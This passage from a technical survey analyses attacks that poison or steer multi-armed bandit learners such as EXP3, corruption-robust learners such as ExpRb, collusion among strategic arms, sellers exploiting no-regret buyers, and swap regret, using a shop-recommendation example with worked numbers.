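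For EXP3, a rough calculation also points toward the higher figure. Suppose the manufacturer has already pushed the toaster's probability down to 1 in 100 and then reports a loss of 1 for both products. The estimated losses are equal on average, but their random errors pull the toaster's probability p back toward one half, by about η²(1/2 − p) per round. For tuned EXP3 over a million rounds, this drift alone would bring the toaster's average probability back up to about a quarter, so the manufacturer has to keep steering after the initial push.

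Lowering every kettle loss by a constant g pushes the toaster's probability p down by about ηgp per round. For small p, the two forces balance when gp = η/2. The cost per visitor is about p + g, which is smallest when p and g are both √(η/2), or about 0.02. For a million visitors, the total cost is roughly 41,000, and it grows like T^(3/4), the same order as the upper bound.

The argument extends to other regret rates if the learner uses a larger η, of order T^(α−1). Its regret is still of order T^α, and the attack cost of holding it in place grows like T^((1+α)/2), again matching the upper bound. If this is right, the learner that is hardest to steer toward a hopeless target is fast and noisy, whereas the learner in Theorem 5.2 is slow. The calculation isn't a proof, because it treats random fluctuations approximately and considers only a constant reduction. An attacker who varies the reduction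 could do somewhat better.

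## Learners designed to tolerate corrupted feedback

Several learners have proofs that their true regret stays low even if someone tampers with the feedback, and some of them don't need to know how much tampering to expect. These guarantees are consistent with the result that a sublinear attack cost is enough to steer any no-regret learner, because most of the proofs assume an adversary who acts before the learner draws an arm, and they measure the tampering differently.

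### Tampering before and after the draw

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the model that most of this research uses. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution. In each round, the learner sets its probability of choosing each arm, and the environment draws a reward for every arm. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and all past choices, and may change any of the rewards. The learner draws an arm only after these changes. The total corruption, C, is the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over the rounds.

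Ma and Zhou's attacker acts after the draw, so it needs to change only the chosen arm's loss, and in the simulation with the clicked kettle those changes add up to 14,500. The attack's total corruption is a million, because an adversary who had to act before the draw would have to raise the toaster's loss for every visitor to produce the same false reports. Total corruption is also a million for the attack on the ignored kettle, where the changes to the chosen arm's loss add up to 114,000.

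Yang and colleagues call tampering "targeted" if it happens after the learner draws an arm and "oblivious" if it happens before, although an oblivious attacker may still react to past choices. The distinction disappears for a learner that makes no random draws, because an attacker who knows the learner's rule can predict the next arm and change that arm's reward alone.

The right measure of an attack depends on how the attacker works. Someone with write access to the shop's records changes only the entries that exist, so the attack cost is the natural measure. A bot that loads the home page uses up one visit whichever product it sees. If 10,000 of the million visitors are bots, the total corruption is at most 10,000, even if every bot clicks on kettles and ignores toasters, because the bots' operator could fix each bot's response to every product before the draw. A learner designed for the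 model of Lykouris and colleagues therefore offers more protection against fake visitors than against forged records.

### How random draws limit the damage

Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds can make UCB and similar learners permanently discard the best arm. They instead run several copies of an elimination method, called layers, and pick one at random in each round. The fast layers soon settle on an arm but tolerate little corruption. When a slow layer, which is rarely picked, rejects an arm, the faster layers must drop it too.

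A layer that gets one round in a thousand receives, on average, a thousandth of the corruption. If the total corruption is 1,000, about 1 unit reaches that layer, which then behaves almost as if nobody had tampered with the feedback. The adversary can't concentrate on that layer because it must choose its corruption before the learner draws a layer. If an attacker acts after the draw, every change affects a result that the learner uses. In the manufacturer's attack, every toaster result in every layer would be false.

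In this first design, corruption adds regret proportional to K × C, multiplied by a sum of 1/gap over the worse arms and by logarithms. Later designs reduced this. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* presents a learner that works in epochs and draws an arm less often the worse it looked in the previous epoch, which lowers the added regret to order K × C. However, an adversary can use its whole corruption budget in one epoch to make the arms look alike. The next epoch then becomes much longer, and the learner draws the bad arms more often in it.

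Hu and Chen (2025) removed this weakness in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Each epoch is between 4 and 4.67 times as long as the one before, and any rounds left over go to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. Corruption then adds regret only of order C, regardless of the number of arms, and the learner doesn't need to know C or T.

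Tsallis-INF, a learner by Zimmert and Seldin, finds its probabilities by solving a small optimisation problem in each round. Its regret is of order √(KT) on arbitrary losses and of order (K log T)/Δ when the arms have fixed distributions with a gap of at least Δ. According to Ito's *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021), corruption adds only about √(C × K log T/Δ) to the regret. Ito also proves that no learner can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

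For two products with a gap of 0.5 and a total corruption of a million, a sharper form of this term is about 5,300, leaving out constants. This doesn't give strong protection against steering, because the bound is on observed regret, which steering leaves low anyway. As noted earlier, true regret can exceed observed regret by up to 2C, here two million. The other designs' bounds on true regret also grow at least in proportion to C. Once C equals the number of visitors, those bounds hold even if the shop shows a kettle to everyone, so the steering result doesn't contradict them.

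An attacker who sees the draw can also break a step in the proofs. Ito's analysis assumes that, given the probabilities, the losses don't depend on which arm the learner draws. Suppose both products have a probability of one half and a true loss of 0.5, and an attacker raises the loss of whichever product the shop shows to 1. The learner then always receives a loss of 1, but the probability-weighted average of the two products' losses is only 0.75, because the product not shown keeps its loss of 0.5. The proof works only if these two figures are equal on average. An attacker who follows a template doesn't break this step, since the template sets both losses before the draw, and gets around the bound only by making C large.

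### When the attacker sees the draw

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) studied learners designed for fixed reward distributions when the attacker acts after the learner draws an arm, and compared their results with those for the earlier model. The table gives the regret that tampering adds, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Does the learner know a limit on the tampering? | Tampering before the draw | Tampering after the draw |
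|---|---|---|
| Yes | C | K × attack cost |
| No | C | K × (attack cost)² |

The bottom right entry is for a learner whose regret without tampering has order √(KT). In the same row, a learner that faces tampering only before the draw can keep its regret without tampering logarithmic.

The factor K in the top row comes from an attacker who hides the best arm. Suppose a shop has ten products, and one earns a reward of 0.1 while the rest earn nothing. The attacker reports 0 whenever the shop shows the good product. With a budget of 1,000, it can do this for 10,000 showings. After 50,000 visitors, at least five products have had no more than 10,000 showings each, and the shop can't tell which of them, if any, is the good one. If the good product is among these five, at least 40,000 visitors saw something else, so the regret is at least 4,000. With more products, the shop has to search for longer,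 but the attacker still uses its budget only when the shop shows the good one.

A learner that knows the corruption budget Φ can come close to this lower bound with a method that makes no random draws. Successive elimination shows all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average reward is clearly below the best. Lykouris and colleagues widened the margin to allow for tampering, and Wang and colleagues proved that the widened version also works against an attacker who sees the draw. After N showings of each arm, false reports can shift an average by at most Φ/N. The learner therefore drops an arm only if its average falls short of the best by more than

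2 × (√(ln(2KT/δ)/N) + Φ/N),

where δ is the accepted probability of error. The square root allows for chance, and Φ/N for the attacker.

Suppose the shop wants to withstand as much tampering as the simulated attack on EXP3 used, which means setting Φ = 14,500, and accepts an error probability of two in a million. In the clicked-kettle example, where the rewards are constant, this rule gives the following numbers.

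- Without an attacker, the learner drops the kettle after about 63,400 showings.
- An attacker who spends the full 14,500 can delay this to about 93,500 showings.
- To make the learner drop the toaster instead, the attacker has to spend at least 46,000 or so, by reporting the worst result for every toaster and the best for every kettle during the first 62,000 visits. After that, the toaster never returns and the attack costs nothing more.

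In the simulation, 14,500 was enough to make EXP3 show a kettle to 985,000 visitors, so the improvement is large. But the first 63,400 kettles add 31,700 to the shop's regret even if nobody attacks, compared with EXP3's bound of 1,665. Successive elimination also relies on fixed distributions. If toasters sell badly in summer and well in winter, a learner that starts in summer may drop them before winter.

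The guarantee also holds only within the assumed budget, and Wang and colleagues warn that the learner may have linear regret if the attacker exceeds it. For shops that can't specify a budget, they propose a version that runs in phases, doubling the phase length and halving the assumed budget each time. Once the assumed budget falls below the true one, the learner may drop the best arm, but the arms it keeps are nearly as good. The added regret is then of order K × (attack cost)². With two products, that passes a million once the attack cost reaches about 700.

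A learner can avoid the square only by accepting a weaker regret guarantee without tampering. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that if a learner guarantees regret of at most R₀ without tampering, an attacker can make its regret linear in some two-armed problem by changing the rewards by a total of 2R₀. The earlier comparison of an honest and a tampered shop gives the same figure. In the honest shop with a gap of 0.5, the learner can show at most 2R₀ toasters, and an attacker can make the tampered shop look the same by changing the reward by at most 1 each time a toaster is shown. If R₀ is of order √T, a total change of that order can raise the regret to order T, so the added regret has to grow at least as fast as the square of the total change.

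A learner can tolerate some tampering if it accepts higher regret when there is none. Wang and colleagues also combine several copies of the elimination method, each with a different assumed budget, and use another bandit algorithm to choose among them. One such combination has regret of order √(K × attack cost) × T^(2/3). For the shop, this bound stays below a million until the attack cost reaches about 5,000, but it is already above 10,000 with almost no tampering.

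### Learners that don't expect an attacker

Yang and colleagues were the first to study an attacker of this kind in adversarial bandits. Their impossibility theorem applies to any learner that makes no allowance for an attacker and has expected regret of order √T on every two-armed problem. For any b between 0 and 1/8, some attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2b) can raise the learner's regret to order T^(1−b) with high probability. They derive the same result for EXP3 as a corollary. With b = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, T^(1/2+2b) is about 15,800 and T^(1−b) is about 251,000.

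The proof uses a problem with fixed reward distributions. Like Ma and Zhou's attack, it relies on the idea that a learner with low regret rarely chooses an arm the attacker has made to look worse. Ma and Zhou's attack needs less corruption. A total of only order √T steers the learner to the clicked kettle and makes the true regret grow linearly with T.

In a published review of the paper by Yang and colleagues, one reviewer suspected a gap in this proof. The argument didn't seem to cover a learner that chooses the relevant arm about T/ln T times, although the reviewer thought the problem was fixable. The theorem as published assumes regret of order √T, which seems to exclude this case when the gap between the arms is fixed, because choosing the worse arm that often would cause more regret than that. The general conclusion doesn't depend on this proof, since Bogunovic and colleagues proved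 a separate theorem for learners that have low regret without tampering. Another reviewer called the theorem by Yang and colleagues weak because it shows only that some sublinear budget is enough.

### ExpRb's compensated estimates

Yang and colleagues designed ExpRb, a version of EXP3 that takes a corruption budget Φ as a setting. EXP3 divides each reported result by the probability of choosing that arm, so a false report does the most damage when that probability is low. ExpRb adds compensation to the reward of an arm whose probability has fallen to a new low.

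The algorithm uses rewards, so a loss of 0 is a reward of 1. It keeps a number q for each arm, which starts at 1 and is roughly the lowest probability at which the learner has drawn that arm. Each round has five steps.

1. Turn the weights into probabilities, and mix in a small share γ (gamma) of uniform random choice.
2. Draw an arm and observe the reported reward. Call the arm's probability p.
3. If p is below q, set the compensation to Φ × (1 − p/q), or to 1 if that is smaller. Then lower q to p, or to (1 − 1/Φ) × q if that is higher. If p isn't below q, the compensation is 0 and q stays the same.
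4. Add the compensation to the reward and divide the sum by p. This is the estimate for the chosen arm, and the estimate for every other arm is 0.
5. Multiply the chosen arm's weight by exp(γ × estimate/K).

For example, suppose Φ is 1,000 and the toaster's q is 0.5. If the learner draws the toaster with probability 0.4998, the compensation is 1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4, and q falls to 0.4998. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the formula gives 200, so the compensation is capped at 1 and q falls only to 0.4995, which leaves room for more compensation at the next draw.

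The compensation has this form so that it offsets all but at most Φ of the damage an attacker with budget Φ can do to the arm's total estimated reward. Dividing Φ × (1 − p/q) by p gives Φ/p − Φ/q. Each new q equals the last p, so the intermediate terms cancel when summed over rounds. By the time q has fallen to a given value, the compensation has added at least Φ/q − Φ to the total. The attacker does the most damage by spending the whole budget when the arm's probability is lowest, which removes Φ/q from the total. In rounds where the cap applies, a compensation of 1 covers the largest change the attacker could have made in that round.

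The learner also has to avoid giving away too much. For each arm, the compensation adds up to at most Φ times the logarithm of 1/q at the end of the run, and the uniform choices keep every probability above γ/K. Yang and colleagues therefore get a limit of KΦ ln(K/γ) on the total over all arms. Their regret bound for ExpRb is of order

√(K ln K × T) + KΦ log T.

The first term is EXP3's usual regret, and the second is the regret added by the compensation. Regret here is the difference between the best arm's true rewards and the reported rewards the learner received. If the attacker changes only the records, the true regret can be larger by at most Φ, which doesn't change the order of the bound. Unlike successive elimination, ExpRb keeps this guarantee when the true losses change arbitrarily over time.

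Without its unknown constants, the bound is about 30,000 for a shop with two products, a million visitors and a budget of Φ = 1,000. A budget of 15,800 raises it to about 440,000, and just above 36,000 the bound exceeds the number of visitors and so guarantees nothing. The bound is a smaller share of the visitors in larger shops. With a hundred million visitors and a budget of 10,000, it is about 380,000, or 0.4 per cent of them.

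### Ma and Zhou's tests of ExpRb

Ma and Zhou ran both their attacks against ExpRb with budgets of T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9. The table shows the results for a million rounds. For the clicked kettle, the paper's round counts are ten times too large (for example, 9.83 × 10⁶ in a run of 10⁶ rounds), but its percentages agree with the attack costs.

| Target | Budget Φ | Kettle's share | Attack cost | Attack cost divided by Φ |
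|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked kettle | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 17 |
| Clicked kettle | 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 6.5 |
| Clicked kettle | 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 1.5 |
| Ignored kettle | 1,000 | 89.7% | 140,000 | 140 |
| Ignored kettle | 15,800 | 66.5% | 362,000 | 23 |
| Ignored kettle | 251,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 | 2.1 |

Ma and Zhou conclude that ExpRb is more robust than EXP3 but fails to defend against their attack. However, the attacker exceeded the budget ExpRb assumed in all six runs, so ExpRb's guarantee didn't apply and the tests don't refute it. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that ExpRb doesn't directly apply as a defence, because their attacker has no fixed budget and corrupts the feedback as much as the learner's choices require. They write that they only "pretend" ExpRb assumes some budget.

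A larger Φ forces the attacker to tamper more, but the shop can't just raise Φ until it exceeds the total tampering. Judging by the second row, setting Φ to 17,300, the total in the first row, would have raised the total above 100,000. The regret bound would also have risen to nearly half a million. Whether ExpRb helps therefore depends on something outside the algorithm, such as a limit on the attacker's access or money, keeping the tampering below Φ.

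The falling shares in the table also overstate how well the learner does with a large budget. Choosing between the two products at random would show the kettle to 50 per cent of visitors, so a share of 50.7 per cent means the learner has learned almost nothing. The shop in that run loses about 507,000 compared with showing only toasters.

The compensation accounts for most of this. Whenever the toaster's probability falls to a new low, the compensation raises the toaster's estimate, which pushes the probability back up. The toaster can lose visitors only as fast as q falls, and with a large Φ this takes most of the run. A calculation using only the average compensation gives about 100,000 toasters for the clicked kettle at the middle budget and 365,000 at the largest, compared with 103,000 and 368,000 in the simulations.

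ExpRb compensates an arm in the same way whether or not anyone is attacking. If no one is attacking and the toaster's loss is 0.5 lower than the kettle's, the same calculation applies with the two products swapped. With the largest budget, ExpRb would show the kettle about 365,000 times, for a regret of more than 180,000. Even with the middle budget, the regret would be about 50,000, or thirty times EXP3's bound.

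### What a bound on true regret guarantees about the target

If the attacker stays within the budget, a robust learner's guarantee limits its true regret to some number R. Suppose there are two arms and the target's true loss is higher than the other arm's by at least Δ in every round. Each choice of the target then adds at least Δ to the true regret, so the learner chooses it at most R/Δ times on average, whatever the attacker reports. Ito's proofs start from a similar inequality, which allows for corruption by letting the regret be as much as C below Δ times the number of such choices.

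With the figure of 30,000 for ExpRb at Φ = 1,000, again without constants, the limits for a million visitors are as follows.

| How much worse the kettle is | Most visitors who can see a kettle, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 |
| 0.05 | 600,000 |
| 0.03 or less | no limit |

A manufacturer with a budget of 1,000 can't steer this shop to the clicked kettle. But if its kettle is nearly as good as the toaster, the shop could show it to everyone without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also permits this when the two products are equally good, and in Ma and Zhou's example, where the gap shrinks as T grows. Ma and Zhou therefore consider it an open problem to defend against an attacker who promotes a target, even for learners that recover low regret under attack.

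With three or more arms, the argument also requires that no other arm ever has a lower loss than the one used for comparison. Suppose the shop also sells a gift set that is worse than the toaster overall but has a loss 0.2 lower than the toaster's for 100,000 visitors around Christmas. Showing those visitors the gift set instead of the toaster reduces the learner's true regret by 20,000. The learner could then show the kettle 40,000 more times, with a loss 0.5 higher than the toaster's each time, and have the same regret as before.

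Successive elimination gives some protection in near-ties that its regret bound doesn't guarantee. As long as the tampering stays within Φ and the distributions are fixed, the method almost certainly never drops the best arm, and it plays all remaining arms equally often. With two products, a kettle that isn't truly better can therefore get at most about half the visitors. If the products are equally good, the learner keeps both and splits the visitors evenly.

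## When the arms themselves are the manipulators

So far, the kettle manufacturer has needed access to the shop's records, but suppliers can also steer a learner openly by choosing how much to pay it. Suppose each manufacturer sets a commission that the shop earns whenever it shows that manufacturer's product, and EXP3 uses these commissions as its rewards. Each showing is worth 1 to the kettle manufacturer and 0.8 to the toaster manufacturer. Nobody falsifies anything, so observed regret equals true regret, but the shop can still earn almost nothing.

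Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study arms that act strategically in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*. In each round, the chosen arm receives a private reward between 0 and 1, passes part of it to the learner and keeps the rest. The other arms get nothing. The learner sees only the amount passed on, while the arms know the learner's algorithm and one another's reward distributions. The model could describe contractors whom a client hires repeatedly, or sellers who decide how large a discount to offer.

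### Competing or sharing

If the two makers compete, the kettle's maker pays slightly more than 0.8, which the toaster's maker can't match without losing money. EXP3 then shows kettles to nearly everyone. The kettle's maker keeps about 0.2 per visitor, and the toaster's maker earns nothing.

If both pay nothing instead, the two products give EXP3 the same reward, so it shows them about equally often. The kettle's maker then earns about 0.5 per visitor and the toaster's maker about 0.4. The approximate totals for a million visitors are as follows.

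| | Shop | Kettle's maker | Toaster's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Sharing | 0 | 500,000 | 400,000 |

When the makers share, the shop has no regret, because neither product pays it a commission. Its policy regret is also zero, because it would have received nothing even if it had shown only kettles from the start.

An arrangement between two arms to share can last only if neither gains much by breaking it. Braverman and colleagues prove that any low-regret learner can face such an arrangement. The simplest case has two arms that each receive a private reward of 1 and can see each other's payments. Each arm pays nothing until the other pays something, and from then on it passes on its whole reward.

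Suppose the kettle's maker cheats by paying a small commission, so the toaster's maker starts paying 1. If the kettle's maker then pays w, it keeps 1 − w each time the shop shows a kettle, which is the extra amount the shop would have received by showing a toaster. The cheat's further profit is therefore part of the shop's regret, and the regret bound limits it.

For EXP3 with a million visitors, an arm that cheats earns at most 1,665 from then on, plus at most 1 in the round where it starts. An arm that keeps to the arrangement earns half of what is left, so an arm can gain by cheating only during roughly the last 3,300 visits. The arrangement is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that an arm gains very little by cheating. A lower regret bound makes the arrangement more stable because it reduces that possible gain.

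### How the arms keep their shares equal

Makers often can't see each other's commissions, only which product the shop shows. The kettle's maker could then secretly pay a little to attract more visitors. Braverman and colleagues give the arms a rule that deals with this. It uses a small payment θ (theta) and a tolerance B, and each arm follows it in every round:

- If the arm has had fewer rounds than its rival and is also less likely to be the learner's next choice, it offers θ.
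- Otherwise it offers nothing.
- If it ever falls more than B rounds behind, it passes on its whole reward from then on.

The small payment works like an attacker's small gap between the target and the other arms. When kettles are ahead and also more likely to be shown next, the toaster's maker offers θ and the kettle's maker offers 0, so each kettle shown adds θ to the learner's regret for not showing toasters. If δ is the learner's regret bound, these rounds can increase the kettles' lead by only about 2δ/θ. When the product that is behind is more likely to be shown next, the learner's own draws tend to restore the balance.

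A larger θ keeps the shares closer together, but the arms pay the shop more. The proof uses θ = √(δ/T), so δ/θ and θT, the most the arms could pay, both equal √(Tδ). An attacker who knows T would choose a fixed gap of the same size to promote a target that always has the maximum loss. For a learner with regret of order √T, the shop's income is at most of order T^(3/4).

When one maker's extra visitors exceed the tolerance, B = 6√(Tδ), its rival retaliates by paying everything it receives. The kettle's maker could then keep at most about 0.2 per visitor, compared with 0.5 under sharing.

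The theorem requires δ to be at least √(T ln T), which is about 3,700 for a million visitors. With that value, θ is 0.061, and the shop receives at most about 61,000 visitors instead of 800,000. But the tolerance is 366,000 visitors, or about 37 per cent, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything close to equal shares with a million visitors. With ten billion, the tolerance falls to about 4 per cent.

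With K arms, a similar rule works if the two highest average rewards differ by at most 1/K of the highest and K is small compared with T. For rewards of 1 and 0.8, this allows up to five arms. If the gap is larger, the best arm would rather compete than accept an equal share.

Two arms can solve this problem by dividing the rounds in proportion to their average rewards. If the toaster were worth only 0.3 to its maker, the kettle's maker could earn 0.7 per visitor by competing but only 0.5 from an equal split. A proportional split would give the kettle's maker 77 per cent of the visitors, and so 0.77 per visitor. Whether more than two arms can sustain unequal shares in this way is an open question.

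These theorems show that a bad equilibrium exists, but they don't rule out better ones. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether some low-regret learner also has an equilibrium in which it earns a substantial amount. The rule for hidden commissions is also hard to follow, because each maker must calculate the learner's current probabilities by assuming that the other maker is following the rule too.

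### Charging the second-highest reward

Braverman and colleagues also design a learner that does get paid. It works like an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

1. Choose each arm once, and treat its payment w as a statement of its average reward.
2. Tell the arm with the highest payment what the second-highest was. This becomes its price per round.
3. Choose that arm for nearly all the remaining rounds, as long as it pays exactly this price. Stop at the first failure. If it never fails, give it one free round.
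4. Finish by giving the other arms one free round each, and then every arm about u + ln w more, where u is a constant large enough to keep this number positive for honest arms.

The free rounds at the end give each arm a reason to report its average reward honestly. An arm with average reward μ pays w at the start and later receives free rounds worth μ(u + ln w). A small increase in w adds 1 per unit to the payment and μ/w per unit to the value of the free rounds. These are equal when w = μ, so the arm does best by paying its true average, whatever the other arms do.

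In the example, the kettle's maker pays 0.8 for nearly every visitor, and the shop earns almost 800,000. Braverman and colleagues prove that if a mechanism gives every arm one strategy that is best whatever the other arms do, it cannot guarantee more than the second-highest average plus a vanishing share of the gap between that and the highest.

The learner does all its learning at the start, so it fails if rewards change. If showing a kettle is worth only 0.5 to its maker after the first month, the maker stops paying 0.8, the shop stops showing kettles, and the learner has no rule for what to show next. If showing a toaster becomes worth 1 to its maker instead, the shop keeps collecting 0.8 from the kettle's maker and never finds out. A learner that kept testing the arms could respond to such changes, but Braverman and colleagues suspect that this would make collusion possible again.

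A second version allows for some arms that pass on everything they receive. It secures the second-highest average among the strategic arms or the highest average among the others, whichever is higher, minus a margin for random error. With two arms, the margin is 1.16 over a million rounds, which is more than the largest possible reward, and 0.17 over a billion.

### How a patient seller exploits a learner

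Collusion requires at least two arms, but a single opponent can also exploit many no-regret learners by offering high rewards early and low rewards later. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), by the same four researchers, analyses this in an auction. They call a learner mean-based if it rarely chooses an arm whose total reward so far is clearly below another's. Formally, if one arm's total is more than γT below another's, the learner chooses it with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as T grows. The totals include the rewards each arm would have given in rounds where the learner chose another arm.

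Suppose the shop uses such a learner to bid for an advertising slot in each of a million rounds. The slot's value to the shop varies at random: it is 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The shop knows the current value before it bids and runs a separate learner for each value. A seller who charges a fixed price earns at most 1/4 per round on average, or about 250,000 in total.

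The seller instead lets the shop bid either 0, which buys nothing, or 1, which always wins the slot. The seller charges nothing for a winning bid in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second half. The table shows what the shop would have earned in total by always bidding 1 if the slot had the same value in every round.

| Value of the slot | Total after 500,000 rounds | Change per round afterwards | When the total reaches zero |
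|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0 | never |
| 1/2 | 250,000 | −0.5 | at the end |
| 1/4 | 125,000 | −0.75 | after about 667,000 rounds |

The shop keeps bidding 1 until the total for the current value reaches zero. It pays 1 in every round from 500,000 to 667,000, and in half the rounds after that. The seller earns about 333,000, a third more than with a fixed price.

With more bids to choose from, a seller can take nearly all of the slot's average value, almost 500,000 here. The seller can fix this schedule in advance without knowing how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

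A buyer that never considers bidding above its current value loses less, but in the same example a seller who lowers the price partway through can still earn about 292,000 from it. The buyer can remove the seller's advantage by also keeping low regret against what it would have done if the slot had been worth less. For example, when the slot is worth 1/2, the buyer would find that it does better by copying its own behaviour for a value of 1/4, which is to stop buying at round 667,000. Against such a buyer, no seller can earn more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

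### Swap regret

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends this analysis from auctions to repeated two-player games. It compares the opponent's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn in a single game by first announcing a possibly randomized strategy and then letting the learner respond as well as possible.

If none of the learner's arms is redundant, the opponent can earn arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. It plays the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly best for the learner. The learner can then choose other arms in only a vanishing share of rounds.

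Deng and colleagues also give a game in which the opponent earns more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first. The number g is small and positive, and it shrinks as T grows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, g | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

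The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it announced that it would play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner would choose Middle. In the repeated game, the opponent plays Top for the first half of the rounds and Bottom for the second.

In a game of a million rounds, the learner settles on Left early in the first half. After the change, Left quickly loses its small lead, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is always 0. Middle would now give the learner 1 per round, but it starts the second half with a total of about −500,000 and doesn't get back to 0 until the end. The opponent therefore earns 2 in nearly every round of the second half, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

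The learner has almost no ordinary regret, because none of the three columns would have earned much more than 0 over the whole game. But it would have gained about 500,000 by choosing Middle every time it chose Right. Swap regret measures this kind of missed gain. It is the most the learner could have gained in hindsight with a rule that replaces each arm, wherever the learner chose it, with a particular other arm or leaves it unchanged. Formally, it is the largest value, over all functions π from arms to arms, of

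the sum over rounds of (reward of π(chosen arm) − reward of the chosen arm).

Ordinary regret compares the learner's choices only with playing the same arm in every round, while swap regret lets the replacement depend on which arm the learner chose. If swap regret is sublinear, a single opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. This is because any arm the learner chooses in a substantial share of rounds must be close to the best response to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. The opponent could therefore have earned about as much by announcing that average behaviour in a single game.

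*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that against a learner with low swap regret, an opponent can do no better in the long run than play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent earns more than the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly in T.

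*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cautions that an opponent's earnings can approach the cap very slowly as swap regret falls. It adds, citing Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025), that low swap regret isn't enough in games with private information or several successive moves.

A standard conversion turns a no-regret learner into one with low swap regret, but the converted learner wouldn't protect the shop from every manipulator described so far. It also has low ordinary regret, so an attacker who alters its losses can still steer it. The cap applies to a single opponent playing a fixed game, so it doesn't stop two makers from sharing the market.

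### Whether these results cover EXP3

All these results hold when the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. But they require the learner to have different properties, and EXP3 doesn't have all of them.

| Result | What the learner must have | Does EXP3 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion between arms that see each other's payments | low regret on average | yes |
| Collusion between arms that see only the learner's choices | low regret with probability at least 1 − 1/T² | no, but Exp3.P does |
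| A seller takes nearly the full value | mean-based choices | yes, with enough forced exploration |
| An opponent earns at least about its Stackelberg value | low regret on average | yes |
| An opponent earns at most about its Stackelberg value | low swap regret | yes, with two arms |

With only two arms, low regret implies low swap regret. Swap regret adds only one rule to the comparison, which is to exchange the two arms in every round. The regret for this rule is the sum of the regrets for always choosing one arm and always choosing the other. For the shop with a million visitors, this sum is at most 3,330 on average. The cap also holds for any no-regret learner when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, because the opponent can gain only what the learner loses.

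*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proves that EXP3 is mean-based using a version that chooses each arm with probability at least T^(−1/4), about 3 per cent for a million rounds. Even for this version, the proof's value of γ is about 3.3 at a million rounds. Since γ is meant to be an upper bound on a probability, it is uninformative until it falls below 1, at about 600 million rounds.

The version of EXP3 without forced exploration, which Ma and Zhou attack, probably isn't mean-based. Once an arm falls far behind, EXP3 almost never tries it, so the arm's estimated loss usually stops growing. If the leading arm then becomes bad, the learner may switch long before the true total losses justify it. An opponent who was generous early would have less time to profit.

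### Steering players with small payments

An outsider can also steer the learners in a game towards an outcome that is good for all of them. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, everyone benefits if somebody volunteers, but each player would rather leave it to the others. Ma and colleagues show how a designer can change the payoffs so that everyone volunteers, and note that a malicious designer could use the same method to impose an outcome that harms the players.

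Suppose that two players each have a loss of 0.5 when both make the designer's target move. The designer leaves that outcome unchanged and sets the others as follows:

- If only one player makes the target move, that player's loss is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7.
- If neither does, each has a loss of 0.5.

Each player's loss is now 0.2 lower with the target move, whatever the other player does, so two no-regret learners both play that move in nearly every round. The designer may need taxes as well as subsidies, because some losses have to rise.

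The mediator studied by Zhang and colleagues can only make payments, and the outcome it promotes must already be an equilibrium. It pays each player a small reward, a, for making the target move, plus another 1 if some other player doesn't. This larger payment compensates for the other player's deviation and becomes rare as the players learn.

For n players with regret at most R over T rounds, the mediator sets a = √(4nR/T), and the average payment to each player is at most 2a. With two players, a million rounds and R = 1,665, a is about 0.115, so the average payment is at most about 0.23, with payoffs between 0 and 1. With a hundred million rounds, R is larger, but the limit falls to about 0.07.

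A fixed total budget isn't enough to steer an indefinitely long game. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players can coordinate on either of two equilibria and the mediator wants the better one. The players stay at the worse equilibrium unless the offered payments would give one of them a reason to leave. In those rounds they can collect more than 1/2 between them, so a budget of 100 can draw them away at most 200 times. They then return to the worse equilibrium, and their regret still grows no faster than order √T.

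Steering is also harder in games with several successive moves if the mediator sees only the moves the players actually make. It may have to offer payments at points the players rarely reach, and these payments must be large enough to influence the players despite being rare. No fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every such game. If the limit can grow as T^(1/8), steering works, but the average payment falls only as T^(−1/8), compared with T^(−1/4) in games with a single move.

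## Protecting and monitoring a deployed learner

A useful bound on true regret requires either a limit on the tampering or information besides the reported losses. A shop's owner can arrange for both, though both have drawbacks. The measures in this section protect against false reports, but not against suppliers who openly choose what to pay the learner. For those suppliers, the shop needs a mechanism such as charging the second-highest reward.

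### Limiting how much one source can report

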